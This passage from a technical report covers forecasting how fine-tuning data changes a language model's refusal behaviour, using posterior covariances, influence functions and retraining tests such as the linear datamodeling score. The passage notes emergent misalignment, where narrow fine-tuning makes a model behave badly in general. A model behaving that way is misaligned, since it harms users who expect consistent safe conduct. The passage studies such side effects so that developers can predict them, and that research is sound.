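In this model, the linear forecast is inaccurate only because the shift changes the curvature. The mixed loss has curvature 1 + 9h, but the forecast uses the original value of 1. If the probe loss were ½(w − 1)², with the same curvature as the training loss, the linear forecast would be exact up to h = 1, even though s would be 17 there and reweighting would be useless. Quadrupling nβ doubles s, so reweighting fails at half the shift, but the relative error of the linear forecast stays the same.

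Even when reweighting is not used, the linear forecast of the change in φ is at most s times the standard deviation of φ, because a covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations. Plummer uses the same inequality to bound how fast an average can respond to temperature. If the company forecasts a rise in refusal loss much larger than the fluctuations it measured, s must be well above 1, and the forecast is an extrapolation. Wang and colleagues aimed for changes this large when they reweighted preference pairs, and they rely on the linear theory only for the direction of the intervention.

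Extrapolation can fail even when nothing in the samples indicates a problem. In *Relaxation of finite perturbations*, Boffetta, Lacorata and colleagues derive a fluctuation–response relation that is exact for disturbances of any size. It requires the full equilibrium distribution, including the tails, so applying it to a large disturbance requires good statistics on rare events. One of their examples is a randomly moving particle in a valley that is quadratic within a distance of 1 from the bottom and has straight sides beyond that. Large displacements decay more slowly than small ones because the pull towards the bottom stops growing on the straight sides.

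Suppose that a training loss had this shape and that ΔL = −10w. The minimum of the mixed loss would move to w = 10h, exactly as forecast, until h = 0.1. Beyond that, the slope contributed by the new data would exceed the steepest slope of the training loss, and the weight would grow without limit. Samples clustered tightly around the training minimum would cover only the quadratic part of the loss, so κ₃ would be zero.

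Large disturbances can also reach parts of a system that small ones barely affect. In a simplified model of turbulence, Boffetta and colleagues changed the flow's energy by different amounts. The larger changes involved larger, slower eddies, and the time for the energy difference to halve grew in proportion to its starting size. Networks also have fast and slow directions, so a large data shift will not necessarily behave like a small one scaled up.

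### Training on transcripts alone, but briefly

At equilibrium, the linear forecast for the company's most likely plan, h = 1, is far too high. The table above gives a forecast of 10 and an exact average of 1. In a short run, though, the weights may not move far enough for the curvature to matter.

When the one-weight model is trained by gradient flow on probe data alone, its weight after time t is 1 − e^(−10t). A local posterior whose Gaussian term adds 1/t to the curvature imitates such a run, and its linear forecast at h = 1 is 10/(1 + 1/t).

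| Training time t | Local linear forecast | Weight after the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.095 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.00 |

At t = 0.01 (1,000 steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.00001), the forecast is only 4 per cent too high, even though the training set contains none of the original data. The second-order term of the local posterior is a reasonable guide to this error. It is 9 per cent of the linear term at t = 0.01 and 82 per cent at t = 0.1. The company should therefore judge the size of its shift by both the share of new data and the length of the run.

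This agreement depends on the original loss being fairly flat. The previous section described a direction in which the original loss was much steeper than the transcript loss. A local forecast would fail there at h = 1 unless the run was too short for either curvature to have much effect.

### Van Kampen's objection

Physicists have argued about a similar question since 1971, when Nico van Kampen published an objection to linear response theory. The usual derivation expands a system's motion to first order in the disturbance. In a chaotic system, trajectories that start close together separate exponentially, so the expansion soon becomes useless for any single trajectory. Making the disturbance smaller extends the valid period only slightly. If the separation grows as e^(λt), a disturbance a million times smaller adds only about 14/λ.

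The 2008 review *Fluctuation-Dissipation* gives van Kampen's example of electrons in a conductor. By his argument, their response would stay linear for one second only if the electric field were below 10⁻²⁰ volts per metre. Real conductors respond linearly to far stronger fields. Van Kampen did not deny that the theory provides usable coefficients, but he thought it reached them "by a mathematical exercise" instead of describing the mechanism.

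The main reply is that the theory predicts averages over many trajectories, which are far more regular than individual trajectories. Ryogo Kubo argued that instability even helps, because it mixes the trajectories and so stabilises their distribution. The 2008 review supports this with a derivation that never linearises the motion and needs only the initial change in the probability distribution to be small. Falcioni and Vulpiani conclude in *The relevance of chaos for the linear response theory* (1995) that, for systems with good chaotic properties, the quantity that must be small is the strength of the force times a correlation time. Simulations also support the reply. For an ion in liquid argon, a force of 10⁵ electronvolts per centimetre produced a response close to the one calculated from undisturbed fluctuations.

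To first order, a data shift multiplies the probability of each sample from the one-weight posterior by 1 − nβh(ΔL − average ΔL). At h = 0.01, this factor is negative for about 28 per cent of the samples, which would give them negative probabilities. The forecast of the average weight is still within 9 per cent, because the errors for individual samples largely cancel.

Falcioni and Vulpiani accept that van Kampen's criticism still matters for numerical experiments, and the 2008 review explains why. To measure a response directly, one runs the system with and without the disturbance and averages the difference over many pairs of runs. As the trajectories separate, the differences grow in both directions, so a naive estimate of the error grows exponentially with time and falls only with the square root of the number of pairs. The review notes that this estimate is too pessimistic at short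 times. Khanh's paired runs on modular addition suggest that a company comparing two fine-tuning runs could face the same problem, because the variation between continuations soon exceeded the differences between checkpoints.

The choice of observable matters too. *Response theory* (2020) says that van Kampen's objections to the naive microscopic derivation are fully justified, but that linear response should work for reduced descriptions of a system, at scales where noise has already had its effect. Wormell and Gottwald (2019), in *Linear response for macroscopic observables in high-dimensional systems*, note that some chaotic systems have no linear response, and that researchers widely assume large-scale observables have one even where the microscopic variables do not. By analogy, a linear forecast should work better for a loss averaged over several hundred refusals than for the model's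 reply to one request, although results about physical systems cannot prove this for networks.

Jakšić and Pillet's *Linear response theory* describes the remaining mathematical problem as exchanging two limits, force going to zero and time going to infinity. Physicists derive the formula over a finite time and then want to use it for the final steady state. The paper warns that showing the formula still makes sense after an infinite time is not enough, because the formula involves only the undisturbed system, and one must also control the disturbed system. The covariance at h = 0 has the same limitation, since it can be finite and perfectly measured even when the posterior at h = 0.04 is concentrated in an entirely different region.

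### When another basin becomes better

A *basin* is a region of low loss around one minimum or a connected set of minima. Suppose the chat model has two basins of equal width, and nβ = 1,000. In basin A, where training ended, the training loss is 0 and the loss on transcripts is 0.5. In basin B, the training loss is 0.01 and the loss on transcripts is 0. A loss of zero here means the lowest level. On a mixture in which a fraction h of the data is transcripts, A has loss 0.5h and B has loss 0.01(1 − h). These losses are equal at h = 0.01/0.51, or about 2 per cent.

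With no transcripts, B has a probability of 1/(1 + e¹⁰), about one in 22,000. The linear forecast of this probability uses the covariance over both basins, so it assumes a perfect sampler.

| h | Linear forecast for B | True probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.007 |
| 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.55 |
| 0.03 | 0.0007 | 0.995 |
| 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.99997 |

At h = 0.04, the second-order term would raise the forecast only to about 0.01, but it would still be a clear warning because it would be ten times the linear term. Measuring it requires samples from B, however, and 1,000 independent draws from the full posterior would most likely contain none. A chain that starts at w* and stays in A would contain none however long it ran. If the losses hardly vary within A, samples from that chain would give small values of s and κ₃ and a forecast of little change. The average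 refusal loss could be 1.1 in A and 2.0 in B, and the forecast would still be flat at 1.1.

The stuck magnet in Elliott and Murfet's simulation is an example of this. Its small covariances implied that a weak field would have little effect. But without a field, the arrangement with every spin reversed has the same energy, so even a weak field in the reversed direction makes that arrangement more probable.

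A basin's probability depends on its width as well as its loss. If B were 150 times as wide as A, it would become the more probable basin at about 1 per cent transcripts instead of 2. The local learning coefficient has a similar effect. At nβ = 1,000, lowering B's coefficient by 1 would make B about 1,000 times more probable relative to A, other things being equal, and the switch would occur at about 0.6 per cent.

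A lower nβ makes the change more gradual. At nβ = 100, B starts with a probability of 0.27, and the linear forecast at h = 0.04 is 0.67, compared with a true value of 0.74. So the company could look for rival basins by sampling at a lower nβ, provided the chain can cross between them. This would also require a weaker Gaussian around w*, and the forecast would describe the broader posterior that results.

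Fine-tuning on 4 per cent transcripts would not necessarily take the model to B. The calculation ignores the barrier of higher loss between the basins, and a short run may never cross it. In that case, the local forecast could be right about the actual model even though it is wrong about the full posterior. Magnets can also stay in a less favourable state long after the field changes.

The barrier can also disappear. Suppose that, near its minimum, the training loss along one direction is w³/3 − 0.04w, and that ΔL = w. The mixed loss then has its minimum at w = √(0.04 − h), which starts at 0.2 and moves towards zero as h grows. At h = 0.04 the basin disappears, and the weights have to move to another region of low loss. A linear forecast made at h = 0 predicts that the minimum will have moved by 0.1 at that point, but it has moved by 0.2.

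Here the company would get a warning if it measured again. The basin flattens before it disappears, so the minimum moves faster as h grows, at a rate of 2.5 per unit of h at the start, 5 at h = 0.03 and 25 at h = 0.0396. When two separate basins swap which is more probable, there is no such flattening, and measurements within A need not change at all.

### Transitions in measured posteriors

The magnetic susceptibility of the Ising model grows without limit at the critical temperature in an infinitely large system. Plummer looks for similar peaks in three small statistical models whose Hessians have no inverse. The models are a mixture of Gaussians, a regression whose coefficient matrix has limited rank, and a neural network with ten hidden units. For each one, Plummer samples the posterior at a wide range of inverse temperatures and tracks an *order parameter*, a number that summarises which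 kind of solution the posterior favours. For the network, this is the effective number of hidden units that contribute to the output.

As β rises, this number falls, because the posterior increasingly favours networks in which some units do almost nothing. Its fluctuations, measured as β times its variance, peak where networks with different numbers of active units coexist. The mixture model has similar peaks where one component comes to dominate, and the regression model has them where it loses a rank.

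These peaks support the idea that large fluctuations accompany a reorganisation of the posterior, but they are weaker evidence that fluctuations can be used to forecast one. Plummer changed the temperature rather than the data, and found each peak by measuring on both sides of it. The company starts from one measurement at h = 0 and needs to know whether a peak lies ahead. Plummer also describes the experiments as illustrative, and even the largest is tiny compared with a language model.

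*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* does vary the data, and measures susceptibilities across a range of h. The experiment trains a transformer with 15 million weights on 16 by 16 grids of occupied and empty sites. Here h is the probability that each site is occupied when a grid is generated, rather than a share of probe data. Grids without a connected path of occupied sites from bottom to top are then discarded. The training data cover values of h from 0.35 to 0.6. At each h, the researchers sample a local posterior built from grids with that h, and use the loss on those same grids as the observable.

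Early in training, the susceptibility is negative below h ≈ 0.475, the middle of the training range, and positive above it. A forecast extrapolated from one end of the range would have the wrong sign at the other. The sign change somewhat overstates the failure of linearity, because the observable changes with h as well as the posterior. By the end of training, the susceptibility is close to zero everywhere because the model has learned to fit the whole range. When the researchers count only the losses on sites that must be occupied for a path to exist, the susceptibility stays positive throughout but falls as h rises. In this case, a forecast for a large shift would have the right sign but the wrong size.

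The grids have a phase transition in which connected paths suddenly become common on a very large grid when h passes about 0.593. The researchers saw nothing unusual in the network's susceptibility near this value and attributed this to the small grid they used. They had not designed the experiment to study the transition, and they did not test how much the measurements depend on the sampler's settings. Still, a sharp change in the data does not seem to guarantee a sharp change in the measured response.

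In another experiment, a susceptibility changed sign during training. The model was a transformer that predicts how particles in a box will move, and the data shift gave more weight to states with strong collision forces. The observable was the training loss with only the attention heads free to vary. At first, the shift would have raised this loss. The sign reversed as the model's error on colliding particles dropped quickly. The same measurement with all the weights free to vary stayed flat. A slope measured at one checkpoint can therefore be wrong for a later one, and a measurement over the whole network can miss the change. This matters for companies worried about sudden changes such as emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in general.

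### Measuring again after small steps

The obvious remedy for a changing slope is to forecast in short steps, measuring the covariance again before each one. In the one-weight model, the exact answer for h = 1 is 1. A single linear forecast gives 10, ten steps of 0.1 give 1.63, and a hundred steps of 0.01 give 1.05. Most of the error comes from the early steps, where the slope changes fastest. Averaging the slopes at the two ends of each step reduces the ten-step result from 1.63 to 1.13, and takes eleven measurements.

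Each new measurement requires samples from the posterior for a new mixture. The company could obtain them by continuing its SGLD chain on minibatches that contain the right share of transcripts, or by fine-tuning the model a little and sampling around the new weights. Either way, it would be training on the transcripts, which the method was supposed to avoid. By the earlier estimate, one measurement for a single candidate dataset could take about six times as much computation as a training run, so ten steps could take about sixty times as much.

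A simpler use of the idea, which takes less computation, is to check the slope at one other point. In the one-weight model, the slope falls from 10 at h = 0 to 7.2 at h = 0.02. With 1,000 independent draws at each point, this difference is about five standard errors, whereas 2,000 draws at h = 0 would give a κ₃ only about two standard errors from zero. If the two slopes agree, the company has some reason to trust the forecast between the two points, and a weaker reason to trust it beyond them.

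The company has to decide whether to move the Gaussian that holds the samples near w*. If the Gaussian stays in place, it will hold back every later step. If the company moves it to the new average each time, the result depends on the number of moves. With γ = 300 and h fixed at 0.01 in the one-weight model, the average weight is 0.048 with the Gaussian at its original position, 0.071 after one move and 0.082 after two. With more moves, it approaches 0.092, the value without any Gaussian. Each move acts like a further period of training, so the number of moves should match the length of the planned run.

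Small steps would reveal a basin that is about to disappear, because the slope grows as the basin flattens, but they would miss a separate, better basin, because the chain would follow A for as long as A exists. Physicists detect such cases by raising a field and then lowering it again. If the magnetisation at the same field differs on the way back, the system has more than one stable state. The company could run a similar test by starting from a model already fine-tuned on similar transcripts and slowly restoring the original data. If this model and the original one had different refusal losses at the same mixture, either there would be at least two basins or the steps would be too fast for the weights to settle.

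With two such models, the company could also find the switch by comparing their losses directly, without any covariance. In the example above, the four losses of A and B put it at about 2 per cent, as long as the basins are equally wide. This works only for basins that someone has already found.

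## Tests against retrained models

Only retraining can show whether the forecast works for real networks. Most published tests check whether a method ranks training data correctly, but the company needs to know more than that.

### What a direct test requires

Suppose the company wants to test its forecast that a mixture with 1 per cent transcripts will raise the average refusal loss by 0.0075. Before any retraining, it should record the forecast and the values of γ and nβ used to calculate it. Both values affect the size of the forecast, so choosing them after seeing the retrained models would make the forecast look more accurate than it was. The company should then train some models on the mixture and others on the original data alone, from the same starting weights and for the same number of steps. Without the runs on the original data, it could mistake the effect of further training for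 an effect of the transcripts.

Both kinds of run need to be repeated with different random seeds, which set the order of the training examples and other random choices. Suppose the refusal loss has a standard deviation of 0.02 across otherwise identical runs. With five runs of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.013, which is larger than the predicted rise. Reducing the error to a third of the predicted rise would take 128 runs of each kind. Using the same seeds for both kinds reduces the noise, but only while the paired runs stay similar.

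The effect is easier to detect with 10 per cent transcripts, because the linear forecast rises to 0.075. But the second-order term adds 0.0125 at that share, and five runs of each kind are too few to detect it. Small shifts, for which the linear theory is most reliable, therefore need the most runs to test.

The test should compare the sign, rank and size of the predicted and measured changes, because a forecast can get one of these right and another wrong. If almost every fine-tuning dataset weakens refusals, a correct sign is weak evidence, because always predicting a weakening would nearly always be right. A company needs the rank when it is choosing among ten candidate datasets, and the size when it has only one and must decide whether the side effect is acceptable.

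### The linear datamodeling score

The most direct way to test scores for single examples is to retrain the model without each example in turn, but this takes as many runs as there are examples. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed a cheaper test, the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which needs 100 to 500 retrained models. It applies to any method that gives each training example a score for its effect on a model's output. For one query, such as a recorded refusal, the calculation has five steps:

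1. Draw random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on the query.
3. Add up the scores of the examples in each subset. This sum is the forecast.
4. Rank the subsets by forecast and by recorded loss.
5. Compute Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders agree, −1 if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated.

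The LDS is the average of this correlation over all queries. Park and colleagues point out that adding up influence scores is a first-order approximation in the weights of the examples. The LDS therefore tests a linear forecast of a large change.

Take four training examples with invented scores of 0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.02. There are six subsets of two examples each:

| Examples in subset | Forecast | Rank | Loss after retraining | Rank |
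|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.04 | 1 | 1.40 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.02 | 2 | 1.25 | 3 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.01 | 3 | 1.30 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.00 | 4 | 1.15 | 4 |
| 2 and 4 | −0.01 | 5 | 1.05 | 6 |
| 3 and 4 | −0.03 | 6 | 1.10 | 5 |

Four of the six subsets are one rank out of place, so the squared rank differences add up to 4. Spearman's correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35), or 0.89.

This LDS is high, but the forecasts cover a range of only 0.07, while the losses cover a range of 0.35. The scores are five times too small, an error the LDS does not penalize.

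The LDS also doesn't test predictions about new data, because every subset comes from the original training set. It is a weak test for rare examples too. If 50 of 10,000 training examples are refusals, a random half of the data will usually contain between 18 and 32 of them, so the test doesn't measure the effect of removing them all. And because the score is averaged over queries, a method could get every refusal query wrong and still score well if refusals make up one query in a hundred.

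Random variation in training limits how high the LDS can be. If the seed causes as much variance in a query's loss as the choice of subset does, even a perfect forecast will score only about 0.7. A low LDS can therefore come from noisy retraining as well as from a poor method.

### Results for an image classifier

Kreer and colleagues used the LDS to test the Bayesian influence function (BIF) on ResNet-9, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They set aside 2,500 images, leaving 47,500 for training. They computed scores for a chosen fraction of the training images, the "attribution set", and trained 100 models from scratch on random subsets containing between 10 and 70 per cent of that set. Their queries were the 10,000 test images. They repeated the whole procedure, including retraining and computing the scores, five times with different seeds.

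The BIF matched the Hessian approximation EK-FAC to within the margin of error, doing slightly better on small attribution sets and slightly worse on large ones. Both consistently beat GradSim, which uses only gradients, and TRAK, which approximates the network by a linear model and compresses its gradients. The TRAK result is less informative because TRAK normally averages over several trained models and Kreer and colleagues gave it only one. The GradSim result is more interesting because the covariances ranked the data better than the gradients did, even though with γ/(nβ) at 50 they could have been little more than a noisy measure of gradient similarity.

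The BIF's small advantage over EK-FAC on small datasets might come from the higher-order effects that a covariance includes. Kreer and colleagues find this explanation tempting, but they could not rule out that EK-FAC did worse because of its simplified Hessian.

The tests also covered values of nβ from 100 to 3,000 and γ from 1,000 to 100,000. With a burn-in of 100 steps, the LDS stayed stable as long as the chain's loss levelled off. This suggests that the ranking of predicted changes is robust to these settings, but it is little evidence about their size, because increasing γ a hundredfold can shrink the covariance along a flat direction a hundredfold.

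The scores varied substantially between the five repeats, but the BIF and EK-FAC agreed closely within each one. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions do not fully capture what happens when the data change. Sampling error and the simplified Hessian each affect only one of the methods, so the close agreement makes them unlikely to have caused most of the variation.

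Two features of the experiment make its results harder to apply to fine-tuning. Kreer and colleagues trained the scored model for eight epochs (passes through the data) but the retrained models for only one. In their test of different sampler settings, the smallest subsets had about 475 images, less than half a batch, so one epoch would be a single update. The test therefore measured whether covariances around a fairly well-trained model could predict the losses of models that had barely been trained.

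Kreer and colleagues also give a formula for the LDS that ranks the queries within each subset and then averages over subsets, whereas Park and colleagues rank the subsets for each query and then average over queries. Under the formula of Kreer and colleagues, a method could score well just by identifying photographs that are hard for every model, even if it could not predict the effect of changing the data.

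### Results for a fine-tuned language model

A second experiment by Kreer and colleagues comes closer to the company's situation, because it starts from a pretrained language model. They took Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights, and prepared 4,096 sequences of Wikipedia text for fine-tuning and 256 for evaluation. They then fine-tuned 100 copies of the model, each for one epoch on a random half of the sequences, and computed the LDS:

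| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| GradSim | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

All three scores are low. The BIF's score is half that of EK-FAC, even though it is the best from a wide search over sampler settings. A company that had to choose its settings before retraining would probably do worse.

GradSim performed well, as the theory predicts for very short runs. Each run used half the dataset, or 2,048 sequences, with a batch size of 256, so it made eight updates.

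Kreer and colleagues attribute the BIF's low score to sampling, which they find harder for language models, and expect better samplers to close the gap. The score depended strongly on the sampler's settings here but not in the image experiment, which supports their explanation. But short chains alone cannot explain the low score. Under the plain SGLD rule, the effect of the starting point would fade after about 20 steps along flat directions in both experiments. The image experiment took only a third as many draws and had no burn-in, yet the BIF did well there.

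Another possible cause is that Kreer and colleagues let only the attention weights vary during sampling but fine-tuned all the weights. Sampling all the weights would test this and seems worth doing before concluding that the sampler is at fault.

### The record of classical influence functions

Near a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction, the covariance forecast and the classical influence function have the same leading term. Researchers have tested the influence function for longer, so those results are useful evidence about first-order forecasts in general.

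Forecasts have matched retraining best for simple models. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) retrained logistic regression models, whose regularised loss has a single minimum, after removing between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training data. They tested 1,700 groups of examples from each of five datasets and tried to make the forecasts fail, for instance by removing examples that resembled each other or all affected the same prediction. The forecasts still ranked the groups well, with Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predicted effects were often far from the actual size and usually too small.

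Forecasts of the effect of removing a group of examples tend to be too small because the removal also takes away the curvature that those examples contributed to the training loss. If they supplied a quarter of the curvature along some direction, the weights will move a third further in that direction than forecast, because the remaining data constrain them less. Koh and colleagues found that recalculating the curvature without the group brought the forecasts close to the actual effects on most of the datasets they tested.

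Adding data can instead make a forecast too large, as in the one-weight model, so the company cannot treat its forecast as a lower limit on the side effect. Koh and colleagues constructed cases where the correlation is no longer high, so good ranking is not guaranteed even for simple models.

Results for deep networks have been much worse. The 2020 paper *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* reports that estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks but often inaccurate in deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. Accuracy also depended on the test example and on weight decay, and estimates for ImageNet were highly imprecise.

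Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that the estimates answer a different question from the one retraining answers. They identified five sources of disagreement:

- Retraining usually starts from random weights, while the estimate describes changes near the trained weights.
- Damping holds the estimate close to those weights.
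- Retraining can also improve a network that had not finished training.
- The estimate is linear.
- Software only approximates the inverse Hessian.

Most of the disagreement came from the different starting point, the damping and the unfinished training. For most networks, the errors from the linear approximation and the inverse Hessian were at least ten times smaller. In a two-layer transformer trained on text, unfinished training was the largest source of disagreement.

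Bae, Ng and colleagues therefore proposed another standard of comparison, the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). It subtracts the loss on the removed example while penalizing changes to the network's weights and to its predictions on the training data. The current weights are already the best under these penalties, so the result excludes any effect of further training. The table gives the Spearman correlation between influence estimates and three kinds of measured change, for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

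| Network | Retrained from the original random weights | Retrained from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

These experiments tested only 20 examples, each removed on its own. With so few, correlations between about -0.45 and 0.45 can easily arise by chance. Removing one example from 6,000 also has a tiny effect, so the poor match with retraining does not prove that forecasts would fail for a whole dataset of transcripts. Still, the contrast with the PBRF is large, and researchers continue to take it seriously. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the original influence function's poor practical performance as a reason for using the PBRF.

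Fine-tuning falls between the PBRF and full retraining. Like the PBRF, it starts from the trained weights, so it avoids the problem of full retraining's different starting point. But the PBRF penalizes changes to the model's predictions on its original data, and fine-tuning has no such penalty if the company trains on transcripts alone. A forecast could therefore match the PBRF closely and still fail to predict that the fine-tuned model will refuse less often.

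A linear forecast, which adds up a score for each training example, can work for large random changes to the data, so adding up scores may not be what caused the failures. *Datamodels*, an earlier method, makes forecasts this way. It gets its scores by fitting the outputs of models trained on random subsets, and Park and colleagues report that its forecasts correlate highly with the true outputs. Finding the right scores from one trained model is the hard part, since datamodels may need tens of thousands of models.

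### What happens as the change grows

*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) shows how influence estimates become less accurate as more training data is removed. The researchers removed 100 random groups of each size and predicted the change in loss on 100 test examples. They measured accuracy by rank correlation and by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and falls if the predicted changes are too large or too small.

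| Model and data | Share removed | Rank correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 1% | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| Small network, MNIST | 10% | 0.997 | 0.978 |
| Small network, MNIST | 30% | 0.992 | 0.921 |
| Logistic regression, photographs of dogs and fish | 10% | 0.988 | 0.901 |
| Logistic regression, photographs of dogs and fish | 30% | 0.984 | 0.862 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.986 | 0.891 |

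The ranking stays almost as accurate, but the errors in size grow. Choi and colleagues multiplied each group's predicted weight change by a single factor that accounted for the curvature of the removed examples. This raised R² from 0.921 to 0.964 for the MNIST network at 30 per cent and from 0.891 to 0.965 for ResNet-9, which means much of the error was in the overall size.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by mathematical analysis. Replacing the network with a linear model causes substantial error, but the resulting estimates still separate highly influential examples from unimportant ones. The analysis covers only models with fewer weights than training examples, which excludes many modern networks.

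The company should expect less favourable results for its own forecast. Choi and colleagues compared their estimates with the PBRF, not with retrained models. They also removed groups at random, which leaves the remaining data much like the original, whereas a mixture with 30 per cent transcripts is a different kind of dataset. Neither they nor Kreer and colleagues raised the share of new data, h, in steps and compared the forecast with retrained models at each step. That comparison would show most directly how large h can get before a linear forecast becomes inaccurate.

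### Finding the data that taught a model something

In *Under the Influence* (November 2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested whether the training examples that influence functions score highest are the ones that taught a language model a particular fact or point of grammar. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained new models on the same data without the relevant sentences. Removing sentences with words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation cut the largest model's accuracy on that point of grammar from 86 to 54 per cent, close to guessing, which confirmed that the model had learned it from those sentences.

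The next test used the ten highest-scoring sentences for each query. With the best method for each kind of query, up to 86 per cent of these sentences contained the relevant construction for phrases such as "there are few". The figure was at most 51 per cent for negation and for certain questions, and 30 per cent for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, it was 35 per cent in one corpus and 26 per cent in another. A simple keyword search found the reflexives every time, but did worse than the best influence method on phrases like "there are few", negation and facts.

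Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still related to the query. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". When the query was a fact, most of them mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. Among the three influence methods, the Hessian approximation K-FAC was the most consistent and GradSim was the weakest.

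For reflexives and negation, the methods worked much better when Sindlinger and colleagues scored the difference between a correct sentence and an incorrect one. The company could similarly use as its observable the loss on a refusal minus the loss on a compliant answer to the same request. That would help separate a change in willingness to refuse from a general change in how well the model predicts text.

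This experiment is only indirect evidence that the effects of fine-tuning can be predicted. Sindlinger and colleagues used one seed, did not test the BIF, and did not compare predicted changes in loss with actual ones. Finding some of the right examples among the top ten is also much easier than predicting the combined effect of thousands of examples.

### Which errors a covariance avoids

Estimating a covariance avoids the errors of approximating the inverse Hessian, but it introduces sampling error, which may have limited the BIF's performance on Pythia-14M.

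The forecast can still disagree with retrained models for other reasons. It is still linear in h, and the Gaussian around w* acts like damping. If the network had not finished training, the SGLD chain tends to drift towards lower loss, so the covariance describes a region the network had not reached. Samples around one set of weights also cannot show what training from a different starting point would produce.

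Bae and colleagues found that the approximate inverse Hessian contributed little to the disagreement with retraining, so avoiding it probably wouldn't help much. The close agreement between the BIF and EK-FAC on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this. However, the 2022 experiments used small networks and a different approximation from EK-FAC, and EK-FAC's errors could be larger.

The company can design its test to reduce several of the remaining errors. Fine-tuning from w* fixes the starting point, matching γ to the length of the run makes the damping more realistic, and control runs on the original data let the company subtract the effect of further training. If the forecast still failed, the most likely causes would be the linear approximation and poor sampling. Repeating the test with a smaller share of transcripts and with longer chains would help distinguish between them.

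## Choosing training data from the measured responses

A developer often has the reverse of the company's problem. They know how they want a model to change and need training data that will produce that change. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet propose to find this data by inverting the measured susceptibilities. Each use of their method, also called patterning, ends with retraining, so it also tests whether the susceptibilities correctly predict the direction of change.

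### From a wanted change to example weights

Suppose the company measures susceptibilities for several observables and puts them in a matrix χ, with a row for each observable and a column for each training example. This is the *response matrix*. If the weight of example j changes from 1 to 1 + s_j, and the changes add up to zero, the observables change to first order by

dμ = βχs

To make a forecast, the company would choose the weight changes s and calculate dμ, whereas patterning starts from a target dμ and solves for s.

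There are usually far more examples than observables, so many different weightings would give the same dμ. The *pseudo-inverse* χ† picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weight changes:

s = χ†dμ/β, where χ† = χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹

With a single observable, each example's weight changes in proportion to its susceptibility. For instance, if three examples have susceptibilities of 2, 1 and −3, and β = 1, then lowering the observable by 1 means changing their weights by −2/14, −1/14 and 3/14. With several observables, the factor (χχᵀ)⁻¹ corrects for examples that affect more than one of them. If no weighting can reach the target, a more general form of the pseudo-inverse gives the closest achievable result.

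### Why inversion amplifies errors

Some targets are much harder to reach than others. Suppose the company wants its chat model to get better at both refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. It can add refusals or helpful answers to the training data. The invented figures below show how each loss changes, in hundredths, when one group's share of the data rises by one percentage point.

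| | More refusals | More helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on refusals | −1.0 | 0.9 |
| Loss on helpful answers | 0.9 | −1.0 |

Replacing one point of helpful answers with refusals lowers the refusal loss by 1.9 hundredths and raises the other loss by the same amount. Adding a point of each lowers both losses by only 0.1 hundredths. The numbers 1.9 and 0.1 are the matrix's *singular values*, which measure how strongly the observables respond along independent directions. The pseudo-inverse divides by these values, so lowering one loss by 0.01 while raising the other by 0.01 takes a shift of about half a point between the groups, but lowering both by 0.01 takes ten more points of each group.

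Dividing by a small number also magnifies measurement errors. Suppose sampling error changes both 0.9s to 0.94. The smaller singular value then appears to be 0.06, so the company would add 16.7 points of each group instead of 10. If both are measured as 1.02, the company would conclude that adding both groups makes both losses worse, and would try to remove 50 points of each. Measuring 1.02 instead of 0.9 is an error of about 13 per cent, which is quite possible with 400 draws, where the standard error can be about 11 per cent.

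*Ridge regularisation* limits how much small singular values amplify errors by replacing 1/σ with σ/(σ² + λ) for each singular value σ. The table uses λ = 0.04 and assumes that the response stays linear.

| Measured value (true value 0.90) | Points added to each group, pseudo-inverse | True change in each loss | Points added, ridge | True change in each loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | −0.010 | 2.0 | −0.002 |
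| 0.94 | 16.7 | −0.017 | 1.4 | −0.0014 |
| 1.02 | −50 | +0.050 | −0.5 | +0.0005 |

Ridge cannot correct the wrong sign in the last row, but it makes the resulting harm a hundred times smaller. However, even with perfect measurements, it achieves only a fifth of the wanted improvement. For the easy trade between the two losses, it reduces the shift by only about 1 per cent.

More data may not solve the problem, because the convergence that Elliott and Murfet proved for covariances does not extend to the pseudo-inverse. If a true singular value is zero, its estimate will usually be a tiny nonzero number, and dividing by it gives enormous weights. The ridge version with a fixed λ does converge.

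### The response matrix of a small transformer

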